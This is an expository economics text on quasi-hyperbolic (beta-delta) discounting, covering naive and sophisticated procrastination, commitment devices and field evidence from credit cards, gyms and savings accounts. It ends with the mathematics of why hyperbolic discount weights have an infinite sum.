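Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced the weights to study saving by successive generations. Each generation gives a weight of 1 to its own well-being, βδ to its children's and βδ² to its grandchildren's. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96, parents treat a unit of well-being for their grandchildren as worth 0.96 of a unit for their children. Once the children are in charge, they treat that same unit as worth only 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.672 of a unit for themselves. The parents therefore want the children to save more than the children will, but cannot make them.

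George Akerlof applied the special case δ = 1 to procrastination in 1991. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, replaced the generations with the successive selves of one consumer. He wanted a discount function with the hyperbola's high rate over short delays and low rate over long ones, but nearly as easy to work with as an exponential. With his weights, the value today of a stream of rewards is

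V = r₀ + βδ·W₁, where W₁ = r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + ...

W₁ is an ordinary exponential sum, so W₁ = r₁ + δW₂, and an economist can calculate it one period at a time. This shortcut doesn't work with hyperbolic weights, because the ratio of each weight to the next changes from period to period.

Laibson plotted his weights beside the generalised hyperbola (1+κt)^(−α) to show the resemblance. He used β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 for the weights, and κ = 100,000 and α = 0.05 for the hyperbola.

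| Delay (periods) | Beta-delta weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.41 |

The curves are close at first, largely because this hyperbola loses 44% of its value in the first period and very little afterwards. A standard hyperbola with a moderate κ falls more gradually and would match the beta-delta curve less closely. At 500 periods, however, the hyperbolic weight is about 100 times the beta-delta weight.

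### What the model keeps and drops

Because the beta-delta weights have an exponential tail, their sum is finite:

1 + βδ + βδ² + ... = 1 + βδ(1 + δ + δ² + ...) = 1 + βδ/(1−δ).

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96, the discount weights over an infinite horizon add up to 1 + βδ/(1 − δ) = 1 + 0.672/0.04 = 17.8. The total is finite, which removes the problem of the infinite sum, and β only lowers it from the 25 it would be with β = 1. If δ were 1, the running total would grow by β every period without limit, so such a model needs a last period.

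Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, asks whether you would prefer a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then asks about the same choice a week from now. If a massage is worth its length in minutes, with β = 0.7 and δ ≈ 1, then you choose the shorter massage now (15 against 14). A week ahead, you prefer the longer one (14 against 10.5), and you keep that preference until the shorter one is available.

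A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.5 per hour also takes the shorter massage when it is immediate, but according to the switching-delay formula, she changes her mind an hour earlier. If someone offered to book the longer massage for her half an hour beforehand, with no option to cancel, she would refuse, while the beta-delta discounter would still accept.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Strotz described two ways to respond to such conflicts. A person can bind herself in advance, which economists call *precommitment*, or choose the best plan she will actually follow. Both require her to foresee that her preferences will change. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), compared people who foresee this with people who do not. A *sophisticated* agent knows that her later selves will have the same β as she has now, while a *naive* agent believes that from tomorrow she will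 act as though β were 1.

In their main example, you must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the costs of missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever you write it. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, any future cost counts half as much as an immediate one.

| Week | Cost of writing it now | Cost of writing it next week, as felt now | Cost of writing it in week 4, as felt now |
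|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report in week 1, when the cost is lowest. The naive person compares a cost of 3 now with a discounted cost of 2.5 next week, and puts it off, expecting to write it in week 2. She delays again in week 2, when she compares 5 with 4, and in week 3, when she compares 8 with 6.5. She finally writes it in week 4 at a cost of 13.

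The sophisticated person works backwards. She sees that in week 3 she would put the report off until week 4, so in week 2 her choice is between 5 and 6.5, and she would write it then. Knowing this, she waits in week 1, since 2.5 is less than 3, and writes the report in week 2.

Foresight can also make a person worse off. Suppose instead that a person has a coupon for just one of the four films, and their values are again 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person waits for the best film. A naive person also plans to wait, but gives in and sees the third, since 8 is more than 6.5, the discounted value of the last film. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in at week 3, so in week 2 she would compare 5 with 4 and see the second film. Knowing this too, in week 1 she compares 3 with 2.5 and sees the worst film. She would gladly commit in week 1 to seeing the last film, which is worth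 6.5 to her even then.

Acting early does not prove that someone is patient. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student would write a better paper on Saturday than on Friday, but she knows that on Saturday she would watch football and put the paper off until Sunday. So she writes it on Friday, a day before a time-consistent student would.

A small bias can do a naive person a lot of harm because she repeats the same mistake. Suppose β is 0.95 and the effort a task requires rises by 5% a week. Waiting a week always looks slightly easier, since 0.95 × 1.05 is 0.9975. If the deadline is a year away, she finally does the task with 12.6 times the original effort. A sophisticated person knows when she will do the task if she waits, so she decides to delay at most once. She waits only if the later effort is less than 1/0.95 times the present effort, which limits her loss to about 5%.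 When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated person is the one who can lose a lot from a small bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected that real people are somewhere between the two extremes. They later modelled a *partly naive* person, who expects her future selves to have a β that is below 1 but higher than the true one. The harm from a partial mistake depends on the problem. In the report example, someone who expects her β to be 0.6 foresees that she would delay in week 3, because 8 is more than 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so she writes the report in week 2. Someone who expects 0.65 thinks she would write it in week 3, because 8 is less than 0.65 × 13 = 8.45. In week 2 she therefore compares 5 with 0.5 × 8 = 4 and waits, and she finishes in week 4 like a fully naive person.

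O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naive people's choices can reveal time inconsistency even though naive people don't pay to bind themselves. Suppose a task would bring a later reward of 1 at no cost in the first period, a later reward of 8 at an immediate cost of 5 in the second, and no reward at a cost of 1 in the third. With β = 1/2, a naive person skips the first period because she plans to do the task in the second. In the second period, doing the task is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her and waiting is worth −0.5, so she waits again. She ends up bearing a cost of 1 with no reward, although she could have had a reward of 1 at no cost in the first period. No time-consistent person would do this.

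### An illiquid asset as a commitment device

Strotz thought that people often pay to precommit. In a passage that Laibson quotes, he mentions insurance policies and Christmas clubs, savings schemes whose low returns are otherwise hard to justify. Laibson's own commitment device is an asset that takes a period to sell or borrow against. His sophisticated consumer can hold it alongside another asset that has the same return but can be spent at once. He compares the illiquid asset to the goose that laid the golden eggs, because it yields benefits for years but loses much of its value if its owner tries to get them all immediately.

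Suppose someone with β = 1/2 has 100 to spend over the next two periods, the interest rate is zero, δ is 1 and her utility in each period is the logarithm of her spending. Today both periods are in the future, so β applies equally to both and she wants to spend 50 in each. When the first period arrives, she will want to spend two thirds of what she has, or about 67. If she puts 50 in the illiquid asset today, she will have only 50 available then, so she will spend 50 in each period as planned.

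She can lock up savings this way, but not wages she has yet to receive. If 60 of the 100 is next period's wage, she can lock up only the other 40, and next period she will spend the full 60. Laibson's consumers therefore spend more when their income is high, even if they saw the increase coming and own substantial assets. A contract that forced her to save part of her wage would solve the problem, but Laibson rules such contracts out because her later self could renegotiate one, and because American courts generally award compensation for losses and refuse to enforce penalties. Someone who had only promised to hold her savings would have no loss to claim if she broke the contract.

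Easy credit weakens the commitment device, because a consumer who can quickly borrow against her house can still spend the wealth tied up in it. Laibson calculates that his consumer would require a one-time payment of 9% of a year's output to accept instant credit if β = 0.6, and 1.6% if β = 0.8. If β is close enough to zero, she is happy to have the credit, because she values spending nearly everything now more than restraining her later selves. As Laibson acknowledges, these figures leave out the benefits of credit in an emergency, because nothing unexpected happens in his model.

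The model also predicts that consumers spend all their available money in each period, whereas most people keep some in the bank. Laibson suggests adding unpredictable needs to the model, so that consumers keep some cash in reserve.

### How long is the present?

The length of a model's periods determines which choices β affects. With daily periods, it affects the choice between spending today and spending tomorrow, while with annual periods it has no effect even on the choice between January and December of the same year. Economists have often chosen the period length to match their data or keep the calculations manageable, rather than to reflect how long the present feels.

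Long periods can also produce strange behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which a dollar is worth 6, 11 or 21 in three successive periods, any further dollar in the same period is worth almost nothing, and β is again 1/2. A sophisticated person with one dollar knows that if she waited, she would spend it in the second period, since 11 is more than 10.5. She therefore spends it in the first, since 6 is more than 5.5. Having a second dollar makes her spend nothing in the first period, even though she is richer. If she spent one dollar then, she would spend the other in the second period and have none for the third, for a total value of 6 + 5.5 = 11.5. If she waits, she will spend one dollar in each of the last two periods, which is worth 5.5 + 10.5 = 16.

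In *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, Laibson and Maxted (2022) found jumps like this in a standard model of saving with uncertain income. With β = 0.5 and annual periods, one extra penny could cause a household to cut its spending for the year by roughly 40%. Half-yearly periods gave different jumps. With periods of about two weeks, the jumps disappeared, and shortening the periods further hardly changed the results.

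The reason is that each self can manipulate the next only if it can predict fairly precisely how much money the next will have. Many of a household's good and bad surprises cancel out over a year, so an annual model makes the future look more predictable than it is. The remedy therefore depends on surprises, and Laibson and Maxted show that without them the problem can persist however short the period is.

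For models of household saving, this is a good answer to the complaint that the period length is arbitrary. Experiments suggest that the psychological present lasts between minutes and days, and any value in that range gives nearly the same saving behaviour. The same argument does not help predict a choice between a snack today and a better one tomorrow, because the prediction depends on whether tomorrow counts as "now".

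### More than one equilibrium

A sophisticated person's choice today depends on what she expects to do later, so economists treat her as a series of players in a game. When the game has a last period, they can solve it by working backwards, and Laibson's 1997 model has a single solution as long as income does not fluctuate too much. If the future is endless, there is no last period to start from, and the same preferences can support quite different behaviour.

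Suppose a treat gives a person 10 units of pleasure today and takes away 12 tomorrow, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day. Today she values it at 10 − 0.7 × 0.99 × 12, or about 1.7. If she expects to give in every future day whatever she does now, she does best to give in today. Suppose instead that she expects to abstain as long as she has never lapsed, and to give in every day after a first lapse. Each future lapse is worth 10 − 0.99 × 12 = −1.88 on the day it happens, and the weights she puts on all future days add up to 0.7 × 99 = 69.3. A lapse today would therefore lead to future lapses worth about −130 to her now, which far outweighs the gain of 1.7, so she abstains. Both patterns are equilibria, and she prefers the second every day.

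Laibson had found multiple equilibria of this kind in earlier work and thought they might model willpower. But the theory then no longer predicts what a person will do unless one adds a reason for her to settle on one equilibrium. The second pattern is very close to Ainslie's account of willpower, in which people treat today's choice as a test case for later ones. In his article on "eyes open" self-control, Ainslie argues that beta-delta weights have difficulty predicting how people resist a temptation while giving it their full attention, and that the pure hyperbola predicts this in detail. The difficulty cannot lie only in how beta-delta weights handle bundled choices. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, someone who takes 16 now over 30 tomorrow will choose the 30s if she must decide for two weeks at once, since they are worth 15 + 15 = 30 to her and the 16s are worth 16 + 8 = 24. Ainslie accepts that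 returning to the hyperbola also has a drawback, because one could no longer predict a unique choice from a person's past incentives.

A continuous-time version of the model removes much of the ambiguity. Harris and Laibson (2003), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, proposed it as a way to get rid of the jumps, and developed it further in a 2012 draft. In this version the present lasts for a random length of time and ends at a constant hazard rate λ. When it ends, the weight on everything later drops by the factor β. The average weight at delay t is

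D(t) = (1−β)e^(−(γ+λ)t) + βe^(−γt), where γ = −ln δ.

With β = 0.7, λ = 1 per day and γ close to zero, the expected discount factor is 0.81 after one day and 0.70 after a week. Harris and Laibson then let λ grow without limit, so that the present shrinks to an instant. They prove that the resulting model has only one equilibrium if the consumer's investments have uncertain returns and her strategy depends only on her current wealth. Reducing the uncertainty towards zero then selects one equilibrium for the case without it. The unique prediction depends on the restriction on strategies, which excludes rules that people may really follow, such as abstaining until the first lapse.

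### Whose preferences should measure welfare?

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who gets fat from eating potato chips. She may like chips enough to accept the consequences, in which case she buys the right amount, or she may have a self-control problem and buy too many. Her purchases could be the same either way. An economist who assumes the first explanation for smokers may correctly predict how a cigarette tax will affect sales and still give bad advice about how high the tax should be.

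By one cautious test, an outcome is better only if every one of a person's selves prefers it. Writing the report in week 1 is then better than writing it in week 4. But the test cannot rank week 1 against week 2, because the week-1 self prefers to wait and the week-2 self would like the report already finished. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this test is too strict, because it lets one self veto what nearly all the others want. They prefer a *long-run* test, based on what the person would want at an imaginary earlier date when she had nothing to decide and every week was still in the future. By that test, week 1 is better, because 3 is less than 5.

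The long-run test treats β as a mistake. Akerlof made this explicit, describing the extra weight on today's costs as a kind of illusion. Ignoring β is reasonable if people procrastinate because immediate costs look larger than they are, but it is harder to defend if people actually care more about the present. Phelps and Pollak's model applies the same mathematics to generations, and nobody would say that a generation in it is mistaken about its own interests when it saves less than its parents wished.

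Some results do not depend on which test is used. Even by the standards of her current self, which include β, Laibson's consumer would need compensation for having access to instant credit. In other work on saving, Laibson calculates that hyperbolic consumers would themselves give up nine tenths of a year's income for the government to introduce the best possible saving incentives.

Harris and Laibson reply that the selves disagree less as the present gets shorter. The sum of the weights can be written as β/(1−δ) + (1−β), where the second term is the extra weight on the present. With β = 0.7 and an annual δ of 0.96, that extra weight is 0.3 out of 17.8, or 1.7% of the total, if periods are years, and 0.3 out of 892, or 0.03%, if they are weeks. In the continuous limit its share falls to zero, so every self ranks whole lifetimes of spending in the same way, although each still spends too much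 while it is in control. This result depends on spending being spread over time, so that no single instant contributes much. When one brief act brings a large pleasure and a larger harm later, the self who commits it and the selves who suffer the harm still disagree, however short the present is.

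## Evidence from saving, borrowing, exercise and commitment contracts

Outside the laboratory, economists infer β and δ from what people borrow, save and sign up for. The stakes are much larger than an experimenter's $100, but economists can't hold fixed the other influences on these choices, such as interest rates, lost income, sales pressure and family arguments.

### Card debt alongside retirement savings

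Many American households pay high interest on credit cards while owning substantial wealth in houses and pensions. In *A Debt Puzzle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2001) reported that over 60% of US households with credit cards were paying interest on them. The beta-delta model allows for households that look impatient when they borrow and patient when they build wealth, because β can be low while δ is close to 1.

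*Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these parameters could reproduce household finances. The data came from the Survey of Consumer Finances from 1995 to 2013, and covered households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. For each of four age groups, the researchers calculated the share of households carrying card debt from month to month, the average debt, and the average wealth of households with and without such debt.

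They then simulated naive households with uncertain incomes. These households could borrow on credit cards at 11% a year after inflation or put money into an asset that returned 5% but was costly to sell. The simulation matched the survey best with β = 0.53 (standard error 0.11) and δ = 0.99 per year. Versions with sophisticated households also gave a β below 1. When Laibson and colleagues fixed β at 1, the best-fitting δ was 0.96, and the simulated households borrowed far less than those in the survey.

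| Households aged 51–60 | Survey | Present bias | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share carrying card debt | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| Average card debt, relative to income | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Wealth of those with card debt, in years of income | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Wealth of those without card debt, in years of income | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

The present-bias version fits young households less well. It predicts that debt-free households in their twenties have wealth equal to 2.3 years' income, compared with 1.7 in the survey. A formal test of fit rejects both versions, which is unsurprising when three parameters have to match sixteen precisely measured figures.

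### What separates β from δ

β discounts a later reward only once, while δ discounts it for every year of delay, so a one-year decision depends mostly on β and a thirty-year decision depends much more on δ.

Suppose an extra dollar is equally useful to a household whenever the household spends it. Charging a dollar to a credit card at 11% interest means repaying $1.11 next year, while a dollar saved at 5% grows to $4.32 in 30 years. The table shows what each later sum is worth today.

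| Discount weights | $1.11 repaid in 1 year | $4.32 received in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.53, δ = 0.989 | $0.58 | $1.64 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.96 | $1.07 | $1.27 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.85 | $0.94 | $0.03 |

Borrowing is attractive if the first sum is below $1, and saving is attractive if the second is above $1. Only the present-biased household finds both attractive. An exponential household patient enough to save for retirement would not borrow at 11%, and one impatient enough to borrow would see almost no value in a pension. The contrast is less stark in the full simulation, because extra spending becomes less useful the more a household spends, and bad luck with income pushes even some exponential households into debt.

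The estimate of β depends heavily on which data are used. With only the wealth figures, β rises to 0.76 and the model no longer matches the card debt. With only the card figures, β is 0.48, but the simulated households save too little. Leaving out just the wealth of indebted households gives 0.27. The data are therefore better evidence that β is below 1 than that it is close to 0.53. The estimated long-run discount rate also changed, from 4.3% a year in an earlier version of the study by Tobacman, Laibson and Repetto to about 1% (δ = 0.99).

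The result also depends on interest rates. Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante produced plenty of borrowing without present bias in a 2014 model where cards charged 6% and illiquid wealth returned 6.3%. At those rates, keeping a house while borrowing on a card costs almost nothing. When Laibson and colleagues adopted similar rates, their estimate of β rose to 1.04. Actual card rates seem closer to what Laibson and colleagues originally assumed. In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel describe typical rates well above 10%, on balances that average almost $13,000 among households that carry them. But households might underestimate the gap between the card rate and the return on illiquid wealth. Laibson and colleagues found that the exponential model fitted better when they let households overestimate that return.

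Some households may instead be patient and others impatient. Allowing δ to vary across exponential households roughly halved the misfit, but the remaining misfit was still almost five times that of the present-bias model. In such a mixture, impatient households hold the debt and patient ones hold the wealth, whereas in the survey the indebted households are also fairly wealthy.

Estimates of β from other field studies vary widely. Laibson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.40 for low-wage job seekers and 0.89 for high-wage ones, both by Daniele Paserman, and 0.86 for low-income people deciding when to file their taxes. Most are well below the laboratory average of about 0.94 for money. The low values tend to come from poorer households, where a shortage of cash can look like present bias, as it may have among Halevy's students. The length of the period also matters, because an annual β reflects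 all the extra impatience people show within the first year.

### Stimulus payments and refinancing

If present bias keeps households short of cash, it should also affect how they respond to economic policy. In *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2024) simulated American homeowners with mortgages and credit cards, using the version of the model in which the present lasts only an instant. They chose β = 0.83 and a long-run discount rate of 0.88% a year to match the average card debt (9% of income) and average mortgage debt (51% of home value) in the 2016 survey.

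This β cannot be compared directly with the annual figure of 0.53, because here the household overspends at every instant. A household that has not reached its credit limit spends 1/√β times as much as an exponential household with the same finances and long-run discount rate, or about 10% more. As a result, 12% of the simulated households are at their credit limit, compared with 0.1% in the exponential version. In the survey, about 11% of homeowners had unused credit worth less than two weeks' pay.

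Households at their credit limit spend extra cash quickly. The present-biased households spend 14% of a $1,000 payment within three months, while the exponential ones spend 4%. Studies of real payments find that households spend between 15% and 25%. The response is much smaller if the government takes $1,000 off a mortgage instead of sending cash, because a household at its credit limit cannot spend the extra home equity straight away.

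An interest rate cut works partly by encouraging people to refinance their mortgages and borrow more against their homes. Maxted and colleagues simulate a cut from 1% to 0% with exponential households and with present-biased ones. Spending at first rises by about 3.7% in both cases, but the effect then fades if households are exponential and lasts for at least three years if they are present-biased. Naive households put off even trivial paperwork, but they gradually get round to it and spend the money quickly when they do. If the simulation prevents procrastination for the first three months, the immediate effect roughly doubles but soon fades.

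Maxted and colleagues set the model so that half of the households that would gain from refinancing do it within a year, in line with data from an earlier study, so the delay is not independent evidence for present bias. Exponential households could delay as long if refinancing were enough of a hassle. The share of households with card debt is a better test, because it was not used to choose β. It is 53% in the survey, 47% in the model with present bias and 27% in the model without it. Maxted and colleagues acknowledge that present bias alone cannot explain why some households with plenty of cash spend a large part of a windfall. Their model omits renters and the effects of household spending on wages and prices, so its figures are not forecasts for the whole economy.

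### Paying for gym visits that never happen

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs as records of what people planned and what they did. At two of the clubs, people could buy a monthly membership that cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically, pay for a year in advance at a discount, or buy ten visits for $100.

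Gym members who chose a monthly contract at over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid about $17 per visit. Four in five would have saved money with the ten-visit pass, and the average loss was about $600 over a membership. A few unlucky months are unlikely to explain these losses. The figures cover only the minority of members whose employers did not subsidise the fee.

The contract would have made sense if members had gone as often as they expected. They predicted 9.5 visits a month, which would have cost $7 to $9 each, but made only 4.2. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the cancellation, which cost someone paying $70 a month at least $160. Monthly members were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than annual members, even though they had paid extra for the right to cancel at any time.

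A naive present-biased person would do all of this, because she always expects to exercise next month or to cancel next week. A sophisticated person might also choose the monthly fee, because it makes each extra visit free, which encourages her to go. However, she would not expect to make twice as many visits as she does.

DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several explanations without present bias. Some people may dislike paying per visit, and others may forget to cancel, but neither would lead them to overestimate their attendance. Pressure from sales staff could explain the choice of contract and the late cancellations, but not the predictions. Overconfidence about future efficiency, in which a person with β = 1 wrongly expects to have more free time or find exercise easier, is the hardest alternative to exclude because it explains nearly every finding that naive present bias does. The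 gym records are therefore good evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour, but weak evidence about their discount function.

Paying people to exercise gives a similarly ambiguous result. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to attend a gym several times in one month and found that attendance stayed higher afterwards. The whole increase came from people who had not been regulars. The payment may have helped procrastinators get past the unpleasant first visits, but it may also have built a habit in people with no present bias.

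### Locked accounts and penalty contracts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) describe offering a locked savings account to clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family.

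The researchers randomly assigned 1,777 current and former clients to three groups and surveyed them before the experiment began. One group could open the locked account, another received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and the third received no visit. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 accepted. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group left alone, or 81% of the average balance before the experiment. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, they saved roughly 1,700 pesos more on average.

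The survey had asked the usual hypothetical questions about money now and later. Women who were more patient about distant payments than about immediate ones were significantly more likely to open the account. Among men, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. This link is useful because, as Ashraf and colleagues point out, noise or uncertainty about the future could produce such survey answers but not a wish for commitment. *Temptation* models also predict a wish for commitment. In these models, a person's preferences need not change over time, but she dislikes having a tempting option available, even if she resists it.

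Other features of the account may have helped. Clients named a purpose for their savings, most often a celebration or school fees, and the label might have made them reluctant to spend the money. They showed little interest in committing to future deposits, since only two of the 202 chose automatic transfers. Clients may also have been protecting the money from someone else. A woman whose own preferences are consistent over time may still want a lock because her husband would spend the money. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with low bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account.

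Employers can offer commitment too. *Self-Control at Work* (2015), by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, describes a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India. Workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and gave them nothing extra if they met it. Many chose it, and output rose. Output also rose as payday approached, which suggests that the workers cared more about their earnings when the money was close. The workers whose output rose most near payday were also the most likely to choose the penalty contract. Family pressure or a wish to label one's savings would not explain that connection.

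Some saving plans need no penalty. In Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler's American scheme, Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Ashraf and colleagues report that participants' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months, although they could leave the plan at any time. Present bias would explain why people agree more readily to save next year's money than this year's. But staying in the plan requires no action, so inertia may account for much of the increase.

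### Why people accept commitment

Most clients of the Philippine bank turned down the locked account, although it paid the same interest as an ordinary one. Some of them may have been present-biased without realizing it, so their refusal does not show that present bias is rare. Accepting a commitment is also weaker evidence about present bias than it seems.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts under which they would lose money unless they went often. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of them also accepted contracts under which they would lose money unless they went rarely. It is hard to see how both could help the same person with self-control. Some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt they ought to say yes. Acceptance had little connection with estimates of a person's present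 bias, and information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

This criticism applies less to the Philippine and Indian studies than to a simple count of acceptances, because each study links the choice of commitment to a separate sign of present bias. Noise would tend to weaken such a link. However, the Philippine study found a clear link only among women, and it relied on hypothetical survey questions.

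Asking people to predict their own behaviour avoids some of the difficulty. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked payday borrowers how likely they were to borrow again, and how much they would value a reward for staying out of debt. Suppose a borrower thinks she has a 30% chance of earning a $100 reward. If she is content with her future choices, the offer is worth only a little over $30 to her. If she values it at much more, she presumably wants the reward to change her behaviour.

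The borrowers valued the reward at more than their predictions alone would justify. On average, they predicted their repeat borrowing quite accurately, though less experienced borrowers underestimated it. Allcott and colleagues used these answers to estimate β at between 0.74 and 0.83, as Laibson and colleagues report. In Allcott's model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, because they already expect to borrow again and still value the loan. Limits on repeat borrowing, however, might help them repay sooner.

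### Which findings need present bias

Some payday borrowers foresee their borrowing and would pay to reduce it, and some workers choose to face penalties and work harder near payday. Both behaviors are hard to explain without some conflict between present and future preferences. The main alternative explanation, temptation, also involves a self-control problem. Present bias is needed to explain why households hold both card debt and wealth only if they face, and understand, a large gap between the interest they pay and the return they earn. Gym members' overpayment, slow refinancing and the lasting effect of paying people to exercise fit present bias, but mistaken forecasts, hassle or habit could explain them equally well.

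None of these studies tests the hyperbolic curve itself. The household estimates assume beta-delta weights or their continuous-time limit, and demand for commitment is consistent with any discount function that makes people less patient as a reward gets closer.

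## Why hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, and what that breaks

Economists can use beta-delta weights in models that run forever because those weights have a finite sum, but the sum of the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+κt) is infinite. This doesn't affect a single choice between $100 and $110, but an agent with no last step has to compare infinite streams of rewards. Under hyperbolic weights, any stream that stays above some positive level has infinite value, so the agent can't rank such streams by their totals.

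### A total that grows like a logarithm

With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. We can group the weights after the first into blocks that double in length: 1/2 by itself, then 1/3 and 1/4, then 1/5 to 1/8, and so on. Each block adds at least 1/2 to the total. The third, for example, has four weights, none smaller than 1/8. There are infinitely many blocks, so the running total eventually passes any number.

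Changing κ does not make the sum finite. For every delay t from 1 onwards, 1+κt is at most (1+κ)t, so each weight is at least 1/(1+κ) times 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all these delays is infinite and stays infinite when multiplied by 1/(1+κ), so the sum of the weights is infinite too.

The growth is very slow. The area under the curve up to delay n is

∫₀ⁿ dt/(1+κt) = ln(1+κn)/κ,

and the running total is never more than 1 above this. With κ = 1, the first 1,000 weights add up to about 7.5 and the first million to about 14.4. Reaching 100 would take more than 10⁴³ steps. Half of the million-step total lies beyond roughly step 750, whereas an exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 has more than half of her endless total in the first four steps.

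### The boundary at α = 1

The same blocks can be used for the generalised weights (1+κt)^(−α). Far out, each block has twice as many weights as the one before, and each weight is about 2^(−α) times as large, so the block's total changes by a factor of about 2^(1−α). With α = 2, each block adds about half as much as the last, and the sum is finite. With α = 0.5, each block adds about 1.4 times as much as the last, and the sum is infinite. With α = 1, which is the standard hyperbola, each block adds about the same amount, so the sum is also infinite. The sum is therefore finite only if α is greater than 1.

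| Exponent α (κ = 1) | First 1,000 weights | First million weights | Endless total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.8 | 1,999 | infinite |
| 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Experiments can't settle whether people's discount weights have a finite sum. Raising α from 1 to 1.01 lowers the weight at a delay of ten steps by 2.4%, which is far too little to detect in anyone's choices, but it lowers the sum over all delays from infinity to about 101. Green and Myerson usually find exponents below 1, which imply an infinite sum, while the curve fitted to Weitzman's survey has α = 1.78, which implies a finite one. Both conclusions depend on extending the curve far beyond the delays in the data.

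Some curves outside this family come even closer to the boundary. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) includes an example that gives step k the weight 1/(k ln²k). These weights have a finite sum, although they eventually exceed (1+κt)^(−α) for every α above 1.

### An infinite expected lifetime

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the discount function as a survival function, so that D(t) is the probability that the agent's task is still running at time t. Each step then contributes D(t) to the task's expected length, and the sum of the weights is the expected number of steps. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so under this hazard-rate reading the task's expected length is infinite.

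If the agent knew its hazard rate λ, its expected lifetime would be about 1/λ. Under the standard hyperbola, λ is unknown and has an exponential distribution with mean κ, so the expected lifetime is the average of 1/λ over that distribution. Suppose κ is 1. A hazard rate between 0.01 and 0.1 has a probability of about 9% and gives an expected lifetime of 10 to 100 steps. A hazard rate between 0.001 and 0.01 has a probability of about 0.9% and gives an expected lifetime of 100 to 1,000 steps. Each range is about a tenth as likely as the one above it, but its lifetimes are ten times longer, so each adds about the same amount to the average, a little over two steps. There are infinitely many such ranges between 0.1 and zero, so the expected lifetime is infinite.

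With a gamma distribution, α controls how likely very low hazards are. At α = 2, each lower range of hazards is about a hundred times less likely than the one above it, so it contributes a tenth as much to the average, which is finite. At α = 0.5, each lower range contributes about three times as much as the one above it, so the average is infinite.

The agent's expected lifetime is infinite even if it is unlikely to live long. With κ = 1, it has only an even chance of surviving the first step. Every possible hazard is above zero and gives a finite expected lifetime, but the average over hazards is infinite. The expected remaining lifetime stays infinite as the agent survives, because updating its beliefs lowers κ but leaves α unchanged.

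Schultheis and colleagues state the boundary as a theorem. The agent's value is well defined if α is above 1 and rewards have an upper limit, and infinite if α is 1 or less and rewards have a lower limit. The second half needs a slightly stronger condition, that the lower limit is above zero. If an agent receives zero reward at every step, its rewards have a lower limit, but its value is zero under any weights.

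### What goes wrong without a finite total

A reward of 1 at every step has infinite value to a hyperbolic discounter. So do a reward of 2 at every step, a reward of 1 at every step starting a million years from now, and a one-in-a-million chance of any of these. The agent cannot rank them by their values, although most people would find the ranking easy. A loss of 1 at every step has a value of minus infinity, and a gamble with an even chance of that loss or the matching gain has no defined value.

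Even a small probability of endless harm also outweighs any finite benefit. A bargain might offer some pleasure today in return for a loss of 1 at every later step. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 values the losses at 4 and accepts if the pleasure is worth 5. A hyperbolic discounter refuses however large the pleasure is, and would still refuse if the risk of the losses were only one in a billion.

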